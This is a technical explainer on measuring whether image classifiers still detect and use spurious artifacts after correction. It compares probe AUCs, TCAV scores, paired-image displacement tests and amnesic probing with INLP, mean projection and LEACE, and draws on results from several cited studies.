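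The theorem is about loss, while AUC measures ranking, so a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the means are equal. Suppose a coordinate *a* is always 0 without the artifact, and with it is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise. Both means are 0, but the score −*a* is higher for an image with the artifact 90% of the time, so its AUC is 0.9. A probe fitted with the logistic loss would not find this score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that such a probe gives every image the same output when the means are equal, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 on the data that the engineer used to equalise the means.

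That result follows from the construction, so it is not evidence about new images. He and colleagues show that, when the artifact's signal is strong, the squared difference between the means that remains on new data grows with d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of images used for the erasure. Suppose a representation has 512 uncorrelated coordinates and the engineer estimates the mean difference from 2,000 images in each group. Projecting out the estimate leaves a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so a linear probe trained on many new images could reach an AUC of about 0.69.

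Equal means also do not stop a nonlinear probe, as the example of the white and black rulers showed.

### When the probe reads the label

To see how far an unbalanced test set can mislead, suppose that 80% of the photographs with rulers show melanomas, but only 20% of those without do. Consider the network from the earlier example that kept only a1, which carries the label and nothing else about the ruler. When we draw one photograph with a ruler and one without, there are three kinds of pair:

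- In 64% of pairs, the photograph with the ruler shows a melanoma and the other a harmless lesion. The first has the higher a1 92% of the time.
- In 32% of pairs, both lesions have the same label, and a1 is right half the time.
- In 4% of pairs, only the photograph without the ruler shows a melanoma, and a1 is right 8% of the time.

The AUC is the weighted average, 0.75, even though the representation contains no ruler signal. He et al. give 1/2 + |β|/2 as the highest AUC the label alone can produce, where β is the difference between the two melanoma shares. Here that maximum is 0.8. In their hospital dataset, 88% of X-rays with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone can give an AUC of about 0.89 for detecting the tube. An AUC above the maximum shows that the representation carries information about the artifact beyond the label, but an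 AUC below it does not show that such information is absent.

A linear probe can also miss an artifact that is correlated with the label. Suppose a coordinate rises by 3 when there is a ruler and falls by 5 when the lesion is a melanoma, with noise of variance 1. In the same test set, 80% of images with a ruler and 20% of those without one show melanomas, so the coordinate's mean is 3 − 5 × 0.8 = −1 with a ruler and −5 × 0.2 = −1 without one. Because the means are equal, a linear probe for the ruler learns a constant. Among melanomas alone, or harmless lesions alone, the ruler still shifts the coordinate by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98.

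Erasure is likely to cause this cancellation. Suppose rulers are more common in photographs of melanomas, and the average activations of melanomas and harmless lesions differ. If the ruler made no difference to the averages within either class, photographs with rulers would still have a different overall average, because a larger share of them show melanomas. So if erasure makes the overall averages equal, the ruler must make a difference within at least one class. He and colleagues prove this in general. After erasing chest tubes from X-ray embeddings, they could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

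Computing the AUC separately for each class solves this problem. To get a single number, He and colleagues average the class AUCs, weighting each class by its number of pairs of one example with the artifact and one without. On the X-rays, they computed this average only if the test set had at least 20 images with the tube and 20 without it for each diagnosis. The separate values should be reported too, because an average can hide a class in which the probe does well.

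Imbalance also changes the direction of the CAV. In the ruler example with these shares, photographs with rulers have an average a1 of +0.6 and the others −0.6, so the difference between the means is (1.2, 4) rather than (0, 4). Projecting out this direction also removes part of the lesion's signal. Taking the difference between the means within each class and averaging the results gives (0, 4) again. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the CAVs of correlated concepts orthogonal to each other. A VGG-16 corrected with P-ClArC and an orthogonal CAV did well on test images with and without the artifact.

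### Probes that are too weak or too strong

A linear probe can miss artifacts like the white and black rulers, but it can also do badly because it has too few training images or too strong a penalty on its weights. Running a small nonlinear probe as well will show whether the linear form is the problem, and both AUCs are worth reporting if they differ by more than their intervals.

A probe can also be too strong. If there are more coordinates than training images, a linear probe can almost always separate the training images perfectly, whatever their labels. For example, with 2,048 coordinates and 500 photographs, the training AUC will be 1.0 even for shuffled labels, so only the AUC on test images is informative.

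A powerful probe can mislead even when it is tested on new images. The early layers of a network keep most of the image, so a deep enough probe fitted there can learn to recognise rulers by itself, and its AUC will be high for almost any network. Barez and colleagues point out that such a probe shows only that the property is computable from the representation. They advise using simple probes where possible, and describe a measure that reflects how hard the labels are to learn, the minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the artifact labels to someone who already has the representations, and it is small when a probe makes confident, correct predictions after seeing only a few images. The measure is useful when the AUC is close to 1 both before and after the correction, because it can still show that the artifact has become harder to learn.

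### Probing the wrong layer

A probe far from the layer where the network represents the artifact may miss it. Within a convolutional layer, there is a value for every channel at every position in the image, and the engineer has to choose how to combine these before fitting a probe. Averaging over positions can dilute the signal from a ruler that covers only one corner, whereas taking the maximum keeps strong local responses. If the network averages before its final layer, the head receives the average, so a probe fitted to the average is the most relevant to the prediction. A probe fitted to the full map shows what is still available to someone who replaces the averaging step.

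### Decodability before and after correction

No published study appears to fit one CAV before a ClArC correction and another after it and compare their AUCs. Pahde and colleagues evaluated their corrected networks by accuracy, by how much of the prediction heatmaps assigned to the artifact, and by TCAV scores, which measure sensitivity to a CAV. For RR-ClArC, the method they used, comparing the two AUCs would be informative only in the layers after the CAV layer.

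The closest evidence comes from *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026). Lu and Ji corrected a ResNet-50 in seven ways on three datasets: Waterbirds, where background correlates with bird type; CelebA, where gender correlates with hair colour; and SpuCoDogs, where an indoor or outdoor setting correlates with dog size. They then fitted two kinds of new probe to the activations just before the final layer. One was an ordinary linear probe, and the other assigned each image to the group with the nearest mean. With two groups and Euclidean distance, the second is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the means, which is a pattern-CAV with a threshold.

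The table gives their results in percent. The probe accuracies measure how well the probes detect the artifact within each class, and the figures after correction are averages over the seven methods.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after, lowest to highest | Linear probe, before → after | Nearest mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.8 | 20.6 to 81.3 | 85.0 → 84.6 | 89.0 → 89.4 |
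| CelebA | 36.7 | 57.2 to 82.8 | 77.6 → 77.4 | 78.8 → 78.0 |
| SpuCoDogs | 33.4 | 55.8 to 86.0 | 95.1 → 95.2 | 94.1 → 93.2 |

All seven methods improved worst-group accuracy, some by a large margin, but probes fitted afterwards still detected the artifact about as well as before. One method retrains only the classifier, so its activations could not have changed. But four others were trained with a direct penalty on how well the artifact could be predicted within each class. This is a good reason not to rely on a probe that took part in the correction.

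The nearest-mean probe beat the linear probe on Waterbirds, the opposite of what Pahde and colleagues found for pattern-CAVs and filter-CAVs. This is probably because the linear probe had to fit 2,048 weights from a limited number of images, and a filter separates the groups best only when there is enough data to estimate it. Lu and Ji also report accuracy instead of AUC and give no untrained or shuffled-label baseline for the probes, so their figures show that decodability barely changed, but not how far above chance it was.

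*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does report AUCs, but it compares separately trained networks and does not correct an existing one. Some networks were trained on data where a person's sex almost determined the label, and others on balanced or nearly balanced data. The test images had equal numbers of men and women in each class. For face photographs, a linear probe for sex had an AUC of 0.982 in the biased ResNet-50 and 0.972 in the balanced one. For brain scans, the figures were 0.793 and 0.756. The largest fall was in an InceptionV3 network for chest X-rays, from 0.877 to 0.758. Balanced training made sex less decodable in all these cases, but never reduced the AUC to chance, even though it raised worst-group accuracy.

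Results for language models suggest that decodability can also rise. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed debiased models for known biases and found that the harder the training pushed a model away from a bias, the more of that bias its representations encoded. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used the same kind of probe alongside measurements of biased behaviour, and found that it could expose when debiasing was only superficial. An engineer who finds a higher AUC after a correction should check the procedure, but the result may well be real.

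## Measuring how the output responds to the artifact direction

A newly trained probe can show that an artifact is still in the representation, but not whether the head responds to it. To test this, researchers shift the representation in the artifact's direction and record how the output changes. A very small shift gives a derivative, which can differ widely from the effect of a shift as large as the one a real artifact causes, even for the same network.

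### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

As before, f is the head, a(x) is the representation of image x, and v is the CAV scaled to length 1. The directional derivative of the output along the CAV is

S(x) = ∇f(a(x))·v

The directional derivative of the logit along v is the limit of [f(a(x) + εv) − f(a(x))]/ε as ε goes to zero. It gives the change in the logit per unit of movement along v. RR-ClArC adds its square to the training loss. In the ruler example, the derivative for every photograph is 1 with the uncorrected head, a1 + a2 − 2, and 0 with the corrected head, 2·a1.

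Kim and colleagues, who introduced the CAV, also introduced a score that summarises these derivatives. They called the method TCAV, for testing with CAVs:

TCAV score = (number of images with the artifact where S(x) > 0) / (number of images with the artifact)

Dreyer and colleagues expect a network that ignores the artifact to score about 0.5. They take a higher score to mean the artifact raises the output, and a lower score to mean the artifact lowers it.

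With several classes, each class logit has its own score, but the prediction depends on the differences between logits. If a ruler raised every logit by the same amount, every class would have a score of 1 and no prediction would change.

### Shifting by the artifact's real displacement

The finite test uses pairs of images. The engineer takes a photograph without a ruler, x−, makes a copy with a ruler, x+, and runs both through the network up to the chosen layer. The displacement is

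δ = a(x+) − a(x−)

and the result of the test is the change in the logit,

f(a(x−) + δ) − f(a(x−))

Since a(x−) + δ is a(x+), this equals the photograph's logit with the ruler minus its logit without the ruler. The test therefore measures use, as defined at the start, for each photograph separately, and it needs no CAV.

The change in the logit equals the average of ∇f·δ along the straight line from a(x−) to a(x+). The TCAV score uses the derivative only at images that already contain the artifact, and only along v. The two can disagree, but they agree when the head is linear and v points along δ, because the change in the logit is then the derivative times the length of δ.

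If the layers up to a(x) are frozen, δ is the same before and after the correction, so any difference in the result comes from the head. The engineer can also use δ to test photographs that have no clean copy. To estimate what a real ruler contributed to the output, the engineer subtracts the average displacement from the photograph's representation and runs the head on the edited representation. In a convolutional layer this works only after pooling, or if all the rulers are in the same place, because a ruler mainly changes the activations at the positions it covers. The edited representation may also be unlike that of any real photograph.

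Another use of δ is to find out why a correction failed. The displacement splits into a part along the CAV and a remainder:

δ = (δ·v) v + r

Suppose δ has length 4 and its cosine with v is 0.82, the average that Bareeva and colleagues measured for a pattern-CAV. The part along v then has length 3.3, and r has length 2.3. A linear head with a weight of 0 along v and 1 along r has a derivative of zero along v, but the ruler still raises its logit by 2.3. Adding each part to the activation separately would show that the increase comes from r.

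### Why pairs give a better direction than a fitted CAV

A CAV is fitted to two groups of different photographs, so it includes every difference between the groups. In the earlier example, an imbalance in melanomas turned (0, 4) into (1.2, 4). In a pair, the lesion, skin tone, lighting and camera are the same in both photographs, so they cancel in the subtraction and leave a displacement of (0, 4).

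Pairs of images with and without the artifact also show how far the artifact moves the representation, which a CAV of length 1 does not, and how this varies between images. In a VGG-16 network, Dreyer and colleagues found a cosine of over 0.9 between the pattern-CAV and the displacement averaged over all images, compared with less than 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers. The cosine with the displacements of individual images was generally lower. Some of these displacements were very small, for example when the researchers added a black timestamp to a dark background or brightened an X-ray that was already bright. A test that adds the same vector to every image would overstate the effect on these images.

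Image pairs measure the effect of the edit, which may differ from that of a real artifact. A pasted ruler hides some skin and may have visible edges. Pahde and colleagues used automatically estimated masks to cut out real band-aids for pasting, and they describe this evaluation as error-prone. Comparing the pasted ruler with a plain patch of the same size in the same place separates the effect of the ruler from the effect of covering the skin.

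Averaging the changes in the logit can hide an effect that raises it for some images and lowers it for others, so the engineer should also report the average absolute change and the share of photographs whose diagnosis changes. If a correction only multiplied the uncorrected logit by 0.1, the ruler's effect would fall from 4 to 0.4, but every diagnosis would stay the same. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the logit on photographs without rulers accounts for this scaling, giving 4/1.73 = 2.3 before it and 0.4/0.173 = 2.3 after it.

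### Where the TCAV score misleads

The table shows both measurements for six heads in the ruler example. The CAV is (0, 1), the exact direction of the ruler, so none of the errors come from a poor CAV. In the fifth row, s is a feature of the photograph, such as skin tone, that is +1 for half of the photographs with rulers and −1 for the other half. In the sixth row, g(a2) is 0 when a2 is below 1.5, 1 when it is above 2.5, and rises linearly in between.

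| Head | Average size of the derivative | TCAV score | Change in the logit when a ruler appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 + a2 − 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2·a1 + 0.53·a2 − 2.12 | 0.53 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2·a1 + 0.001·a2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2·a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·a1 + 5·s·a2 | 5 | 0.5 | +20 or −20 |
| 2·a1 + 3·g(a2) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 2.8 on average |

The TCAV score depends on the sign of the derivative but not its size. The first three heads all score 1, although the ruler's effect on the third is a thousandth of its effect on the first. The fifth head has a derivative of +5 on half of the photographs and −5 on the other half, so it scores 0.5. Researchers read that score as "no influence", but the ruler determines the diagnosis in nearly every photograph.

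With a linear head, the derivative is the same for every input, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Fine-tuning rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, and even a tiny leftover weight gives a score of 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. A weight of exactly zero, as in the fourth row, also gives a score of 0, because the formula counts only derivatives above zero. Pahde and colleagues state that a derivative of zero corresponds to a score of 0.5, but their formula gives 0. Under the usual reading of the score, a perfect correction would look as if it had made the ruler count strongly against melanoma.

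The sixth head has the flat stretches that the gradient penalty cannot detect. The derivative is 3 for the 6% of photographs with rulers whose a2 is between 1.5 and 2.5, and zero for the rest. The ruler raises the logit by 2.8, but multiplying the average derivative by the distance of 4 predicts a change of only 0.7. The TCAV score of 0.06 wrongly suggests that the ruler lowers the logit.

### Accuracy and TCAV scores after RR-ClArC

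Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks with four datasets. For three of the datasets they planted an artifact in the training images of one class:

- **Bone Age:** hand X-rays of children, sorted into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- **ISIC2019:** skin photographs in eight classes. They hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of 8% to 12.5% of the melanomas, which is hardly visible to a person.
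- **ImageNet:** photographs in 1,000 classes. They printed a timestamp on half of the images of tench, a fish. They also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them as tench.

The fourth dataset, CelebA, already had an artifact. The networks had to tell whether a person's hair was blonde, and people wearing collars were less often blonde.

The researchers fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, using no penalty for the uncorrected ones. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images with the artifact. For CelebA, the images with the artifact were the test photographs that contained a collar. For the other datasets, they added the artifact to every image. The table gives their results before and after RR-ClArC, with accuracies in percent.

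| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with the artifact | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 49.8 → 77.7 | 0.86 → 0.52 |
| | ResNet-18 | 75.1 → 71.1 | 46.3 → 74.2 | 1.00 → 0.39 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 → 77.6 | 44.3 → 70.3 | 0.90 → 0.53 |
| ISIC2019 | VGG-16 | 76.2 → 74.3 | 34.9 → 57.0 | 0.84 → 0.49 |
| | ResNet-18 | 81.8 → 78.5 | 56.8 → 71.2 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
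| | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 → 78.7 | 62.9 → 75.6 | 1.00 → 0.54 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 → 68.5 | 43.5 → 62.6 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| | ResNet-18 | 66.7 → 66.5 | 52.9 → 64.0 | 1.00 → 0.55 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 → 73.9 | 53.2 → 70.8 | 0.99 → 0.56 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 82.8 → 92.6 | 0.37 → 0.54 |
| | ResNet-18 | 96.8 → 95.8 | 58.3 → 75.3 | 0.21 → 0.61 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 → 92.0 | 58.3 → 77.6 | 0.25 → 0.43 |

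RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact in all twelve cases. The researchers also tested P-ClArC, A-ClArC and an older method called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the network's sensitivity to the pixels that the artifact covers. None of these outperformed RR-ClArC on images with the artifact, although P-ClArC tied with it for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Some margins were small. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, RR-ClArC reached 64.0% and A-ClArC 63.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7.

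The paper's preprint reports the same values as this table. Its appendix adds standard errors and the average size of the derivative, |S(x)|, which the TCAV score leaves out.

Dreyer and colleagues probably computed the TCAV score by counting every position in every image, judging by the standard errors. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, the accuracy of 58.3% has a standard error of 3.2 points, which corresponds to about 240 images. The TCAV score of 21.4% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which would take about 10,000 separate counts. ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and 240 × 49 is about 12,000. If they did count this way, each background position has as much weight as each collar position, and the TCAV standard errors are too small because neighbouring positions in an image are not independent.

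### When accuracy, TCAV and the size of the derivative disagree

The next table shows four cases where the measurements lead to different conclusions. The derivative sizes come from the preprint and can be compared only within the same network and dataset.

| Network and dataset | Correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with the artifact | TCAV score | Average size of the derivative |
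|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | None | 73.9 | 53.2 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| | A-ClArC | 71.4 | 69.9 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| | RR-ClArC | 73.9 | 70.8 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | None | 96.6 | 58.3 | 0.25 | 1.47 |
| | RRR | 95.4 | 75.6 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| | RR-ClArC | 92.0 | 77.6 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Bone Age | None | 75.1 | 46.3 | 1.00 | 3.01 |
| | P-ClArC | 75.0 | 70.7 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
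| | A-ClArC | 74.8 | 57.4 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| VGG-16, ISIC2019 | None | 76.2 | 34.9 | 0.84 | 3.68 |
| | RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

For EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC have nearly equal accuracy on images with timestamps, at 69.9% and 70.8%. A-ClArC halved the output's average derivative along the artifact direction, but its TCAV score of 0.90, compared with 0.56 for RR-ClArC, suggests that it hardly changed the network. The TCAV score counts only how often the derivative is positive, and after A-ClArC it was still positive for almost all images. The timestamp reduced the A-ClArC network's accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 3.1 for RR-ClArC, although the A-ClArC network was worse on clean images. An engineer who relied on TCAV would therefore reject A-ClArC, even though it removed most of the accuracy loss caused by the timestamp.

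The opposite error occurs for EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA. RRR has a seemingly perfect TCAV score of 0.50 because positive and negative derivatives are about equally common, as for the head with derivatives of +5 and −5. But its average derivative is still 74% of the original value. RR-ClArC brings the average derivative to 0.00, after rounding, but has a worse TCAV score.

The size of the derivative can also mislead. For ResNet-18 on Bone Age, it is three times as large after P-ClArC as after A-ClArC, but the P-ClArC model performs much better on brightened X-rays. The derivative would be zero if measured before the step that P-ClArC inserts, so the researchers must have measured it after that step. There it measures how sensitive the head is to variation along the CAV, which the head no longer receives.

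### Measuring the quantity that the training minimised

RR-ClArC trains the head to have a small derivative along v. The TCAV score and the average size of the derivative then measure the head's response along the same v. Low values on test images show that the penalty's effect carried over to new images. They don't show that the network ignores the artifact, because a penalty along a random direction unrelated to the artifact would also shrink the derivative along that direction.

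After correction with RR-ClArC, the hidden message still lowers VGG-16's accuracy on ISIC2019 by 17 points, compared with 41 before. This loss remains even though the average derivative fell by 97% and the TCAV score reached 0.49, which would suggest an almost perfect correction. The CAV may have missed part of the displacement, or the head may respond to the full displacement but not to small movements. Adding the parts of δ along v and across it separately would distinguish between these explanations, because only the part along v can have an effect in the second case.

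Accuracy on images with the artifact does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on v. But it changes only when the artifact changes the predicted class, so it can miss an effect that only makes the network less certain.

### Testing along the direction from pairs

Pahde and colleagues avoid the circularity by correcting the network along a fitted CAV, v, and testing it along the displacement δ of each image pair. They compute the TCAV score with ∇f(a(x))·δ in place of ∇f(a(x))·v and report its distance from 0.5. The derivative along δ can still detect any part of the artifact's effect that the CAV missed.

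They use a linear classifier on two coordinates to show why the direction matters. Its weights are w = (1, −1), and the concept moves the activations along c = (1, 1). Since w·c = 1 − 1 = 0, the concept has no effect on the output. They then add noise in a direction unrelated to the concept and fit a CAV of each kind.

Suppose both coordinates have noise of variance 1 and the first has extra noise of variance 1. The filter-CAV gives the noisier coordinate less weight and points along (1, 2). The derivative along the unit vector in this direction is (1 − 2)/√5 = −0.45 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0. If the extra noise is in the second coordinate instead, the filter-CAV points along (2, 1), the derivative is +0.45 and the score is 1. The classifier is the same in both cases and ignores the concept, but the filter-CAV gives a nonzero sensitivity whose sign depends on the noise.

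The pattern-CAV points along (1, 1) in both cases, so the output's derivative along it is 0. This is exact only for the true means. With a finite sample, the derivative would be slightly above or below zero, and the TCAV score of this linear classifier would be 1 or 0 by chance. Pahde and colleagues plot the derivative itself for this example, which avoids the problem.

A filter-CAV can also miss a real dependence. The researchers rendered ten classes of artificial birds, each defined by a single part, such as a beak of a certain shape and colour, with the other parts chosen at random. A network that classifies these birds has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but filter-CAVs did not. For wings in VGG-16, the filter-CAV gave noisy negative derivatives at many positions,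 which outweighed the positive ones at the wing. Most of the underlying classifiers detected the part in new images with over 90% accuracy, so a classifier can be accurate and still give a poor direction for measuring whether the network uses the part.

The usual safeguard is to refit the CAV many times and test whether the scores differ from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues refitted each CAV 500 times on random subsets, and nearly all the scores differed significantly from 0.5. Refitting protects against an unlucky sample but not against a biased method. In the two-coordinate example, almost every refit of the filter-CAV would point in the same wrong direction and give a highly significant result.

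### Results along the paired direction

The next table compares the drop in accuracy caused by the artifact with how far the TCAV score, measured along the paired displacements, is from 0.5. The drop is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on images with the artifact, in percentage points. Pahde and colleagues added one artifact by brightening hand X-rays and the other by printing timestamps on skin photographs. The correction is RR-ClArC with a pattern-CAV.

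| Network | Artifact | Accuracy cost, before → after | Distance of TCAV from 0.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Brightness | 28 → 3 | 0.29 → 0.14 |
| | Timestamp | 54 → 11 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 29 → 19 | 0.14 → 0.01 |
| | Timestamp | 34 → 13 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 33 → 2 | 0.46 → 0.00 |
| | Timestamp | 32 → 13 | 0.39 → 0.05 |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 35 → 13 | 0.47 → 0.06 |
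| | Timestamp | 21 → 15 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The number of points lost fell in every row, and for EfficientNet-B0 both measures indicate that the correction removed most of the effect of brightness. In other rows, the two measures often conflict. Before any correction, the ResNet-50 lost 34 points to timestamps, but its distance was only 0.04, close to the value for a network unaffected by them. After the correction for brightness, the ResNet-50 had a distance of 0.01 but still lost 19 points. The VGG-16 had a larger distance, 0.14, but lost only 3 points.

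Which CAV looks better can also depend on the measure. For VGG-16 with timestamps, a filter-CAV from logistic regression gave a distance of 0.07, better than the pattern-CAV's 0.10. But as described earlier, the network corrected with the pattern-CAV was far more accurate on images with timestamps.

Testing along the paired direction therefore removes the circularity but keeps the other limits of TCAV. The score still doesn't measure the size of the response, and the derivative describes only small movements. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with real band-aids, where the distance in the ResNet-50 fell from 0.27 to 0.04 but the accuracy loss only fell from 5 points to 4.

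The results also depend on how the researchers ran the correction. In an earlier version of the paper, Pahde and colleagues reported the same figures for the uncorrected EfficientNet-B0 on brightness and timestamps, but after correction with the pattern-CAV the distances were 0.37 and 0.38, compared with 0.00 and 0.05 in the published version. Accuracy on brightened X-rays was 61% rather than 75%. They corrected the network after its last convolutional layer in the earlier version and after one of the last three in the published version. This may explain the difference, although other settings may have changed too.

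None of these tables shows how much the logit changes when the artifact appears. Dreyer and colleagues measured this change in their networks before correction, to find the ImageNet classes most affected by timestamps. They added a timestamp to every image, compared the outputs with those for the clean images, and found the largest increases for classes such as web sites, book jackets, menus and digital clocks. Repeating this comparison on the corrected networks would need no CAV or new data.

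## Removing the decodable signal to see whether predictions change

Adding an artifact's displacement to a representation shows whether the head responds to the artifact, but not whether it responds to the part of the signal that a probe detects. To test that, an engineer can erase whatever the probe can detect, run the head on the edited representation without changing its weights, and see whether the predictions change. Erasure also works on archive photographs that have no clean copy.

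### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues call this test amnesic probing. They built it for language models, but it applies to any network split at a layer:

1. Fit a linear probe to check that the property is decodable.
2. Erase the property from the representation until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Run the head on the edited representation and record how the outputs change.
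4. Erase the same number of randomly chosen directions instead, and record the change again.
5. Add the property's true labels to the edited representation, fine-tune the layers after it, and see whether performance recovers.

Any edit can damage a network, and erasing random directions shows how much of the damage comes from losing directions in general. Giving the network back the labels for the erased property tests whether the erasure removed anything else. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

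In the ruler example, suppose half of the photographs of each kind of lesion contain rulers, and the engineer erases the ruler by setting a2 to its average, 2. The uncorrected logit, a1 + a2 − 2, becomes a1. On average it falls by 2 for photographs with rulers and rises by 2 for those without, which closes the gap of 4 that the ruler caused. The corrected logit, 2·a1, doesn't change.

Accuracy can hide this difference. Erasing a2 gives the uncorrected network the same 84% accuracy in every group as the corrected network. If the ruler and label agree in about 81% of the test photographs, the erasure leaves average accuracy unchanged, even though the network relied on the ruler. Recording the change in each photograph's logit is safer. Elazar and colleagues report accuracy alongside the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves.

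They tested BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, by erasing grammatical properties from its last layer before it predicted each word. The table gives their results in percent, for words that BERT could see in its input.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
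|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

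Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about 4. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of erasure, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

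The first row is much weaker evidence. BERT's representation has 768 coordinates, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything. Returning the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had also removed other information.

### Three ways to erase

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove attributes such as gender from representations. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects the direction of its weights out of the representations, and repeats with a new classifier until one can do no better than guessing the most common label.

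Iterative nullspace projection needs several rounds because each round projects out a classifier's weights, which form a filter-CAV, and this generally leaves part of the difference between the group means. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

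Mean projection removes the difference between the group means in one step. Let D be this difference, μ1 − μ0, and let m be the average over all images. For a yes-or-no artifact, the edited representation is

a′ = a − [D·(a − m) / (D·D)] D

Mean projection is P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV and z set to the overall average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one mean projection prevented linear detection of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

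*LEACE* finds the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that makes the group means equal. It rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, projects out the difference between the means, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no artifact, this simplifies to

a′ = a − [h·(a − m) / (h·D)] D

where h = Σ⁻¹D is the filter direction. Both methods move the representation along D, the pattern direction. Mean projection uses the pattern to decide how far to move each image, and LEACE uses the filter, which is less sensitive to noise that the artifact did not cause.

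The earlier example with two correlated coordinates shows the difference. The artifact shifted the mean by (2, 0), each coordinate had variance 1 within a group, and their correlation was 0.8. Suppose half of the images contain the artifact and every method replaces what it removes with the average.

| Method | Directions removed | What remains | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 2 | Nothing | 3 |
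| Mean projection | 1 | a2 | 2 |
| LEACE | 1 | a2, and an estimate of a1 based on a2 | 1.36 |

After INLP's first round, a new linear probe still has an AUC of 0.75, so INLP runs a second round and removes the only direction left. Mean projection sets a1 to its average, 1. LEACE sets it to 1 + 0.8·a2, which preserves the relation between a1 and a2, and a later layer may depend on that relation.

### Replacing INLP with mean projection or LEACE

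*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. Word accuracy before erasure was 94.1%. Each cell below gives two word accuracies, the first after erasing the property and the second after erasing the same number of random directions.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
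|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random erasure did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so the test could not show that BERT used those properties. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage. INLP used 240 to 779 projections, while the other two methods used one per label value (12 to 45).

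After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned the true labels, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87.1% for INLP on grammatical relations. The mean projection and LEACE results exceed the original 94.1% because fine-tuning with explicit labels improves the accuracy of even an unedited model, by 3 to 4 points in the original study. The original 94.1% is therefore too low a target for judging recovery.

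Most of the results come from a single run, and two of the researchers, Fokkens and Sommerauer, had also helped propose mean projection. But the gap between the methods is far larger than the expected variation between runs. The random control for INLP was less stable. For fine parts of speech, it left an accuracy of 4.9%, compared with 56.5% in the original study.

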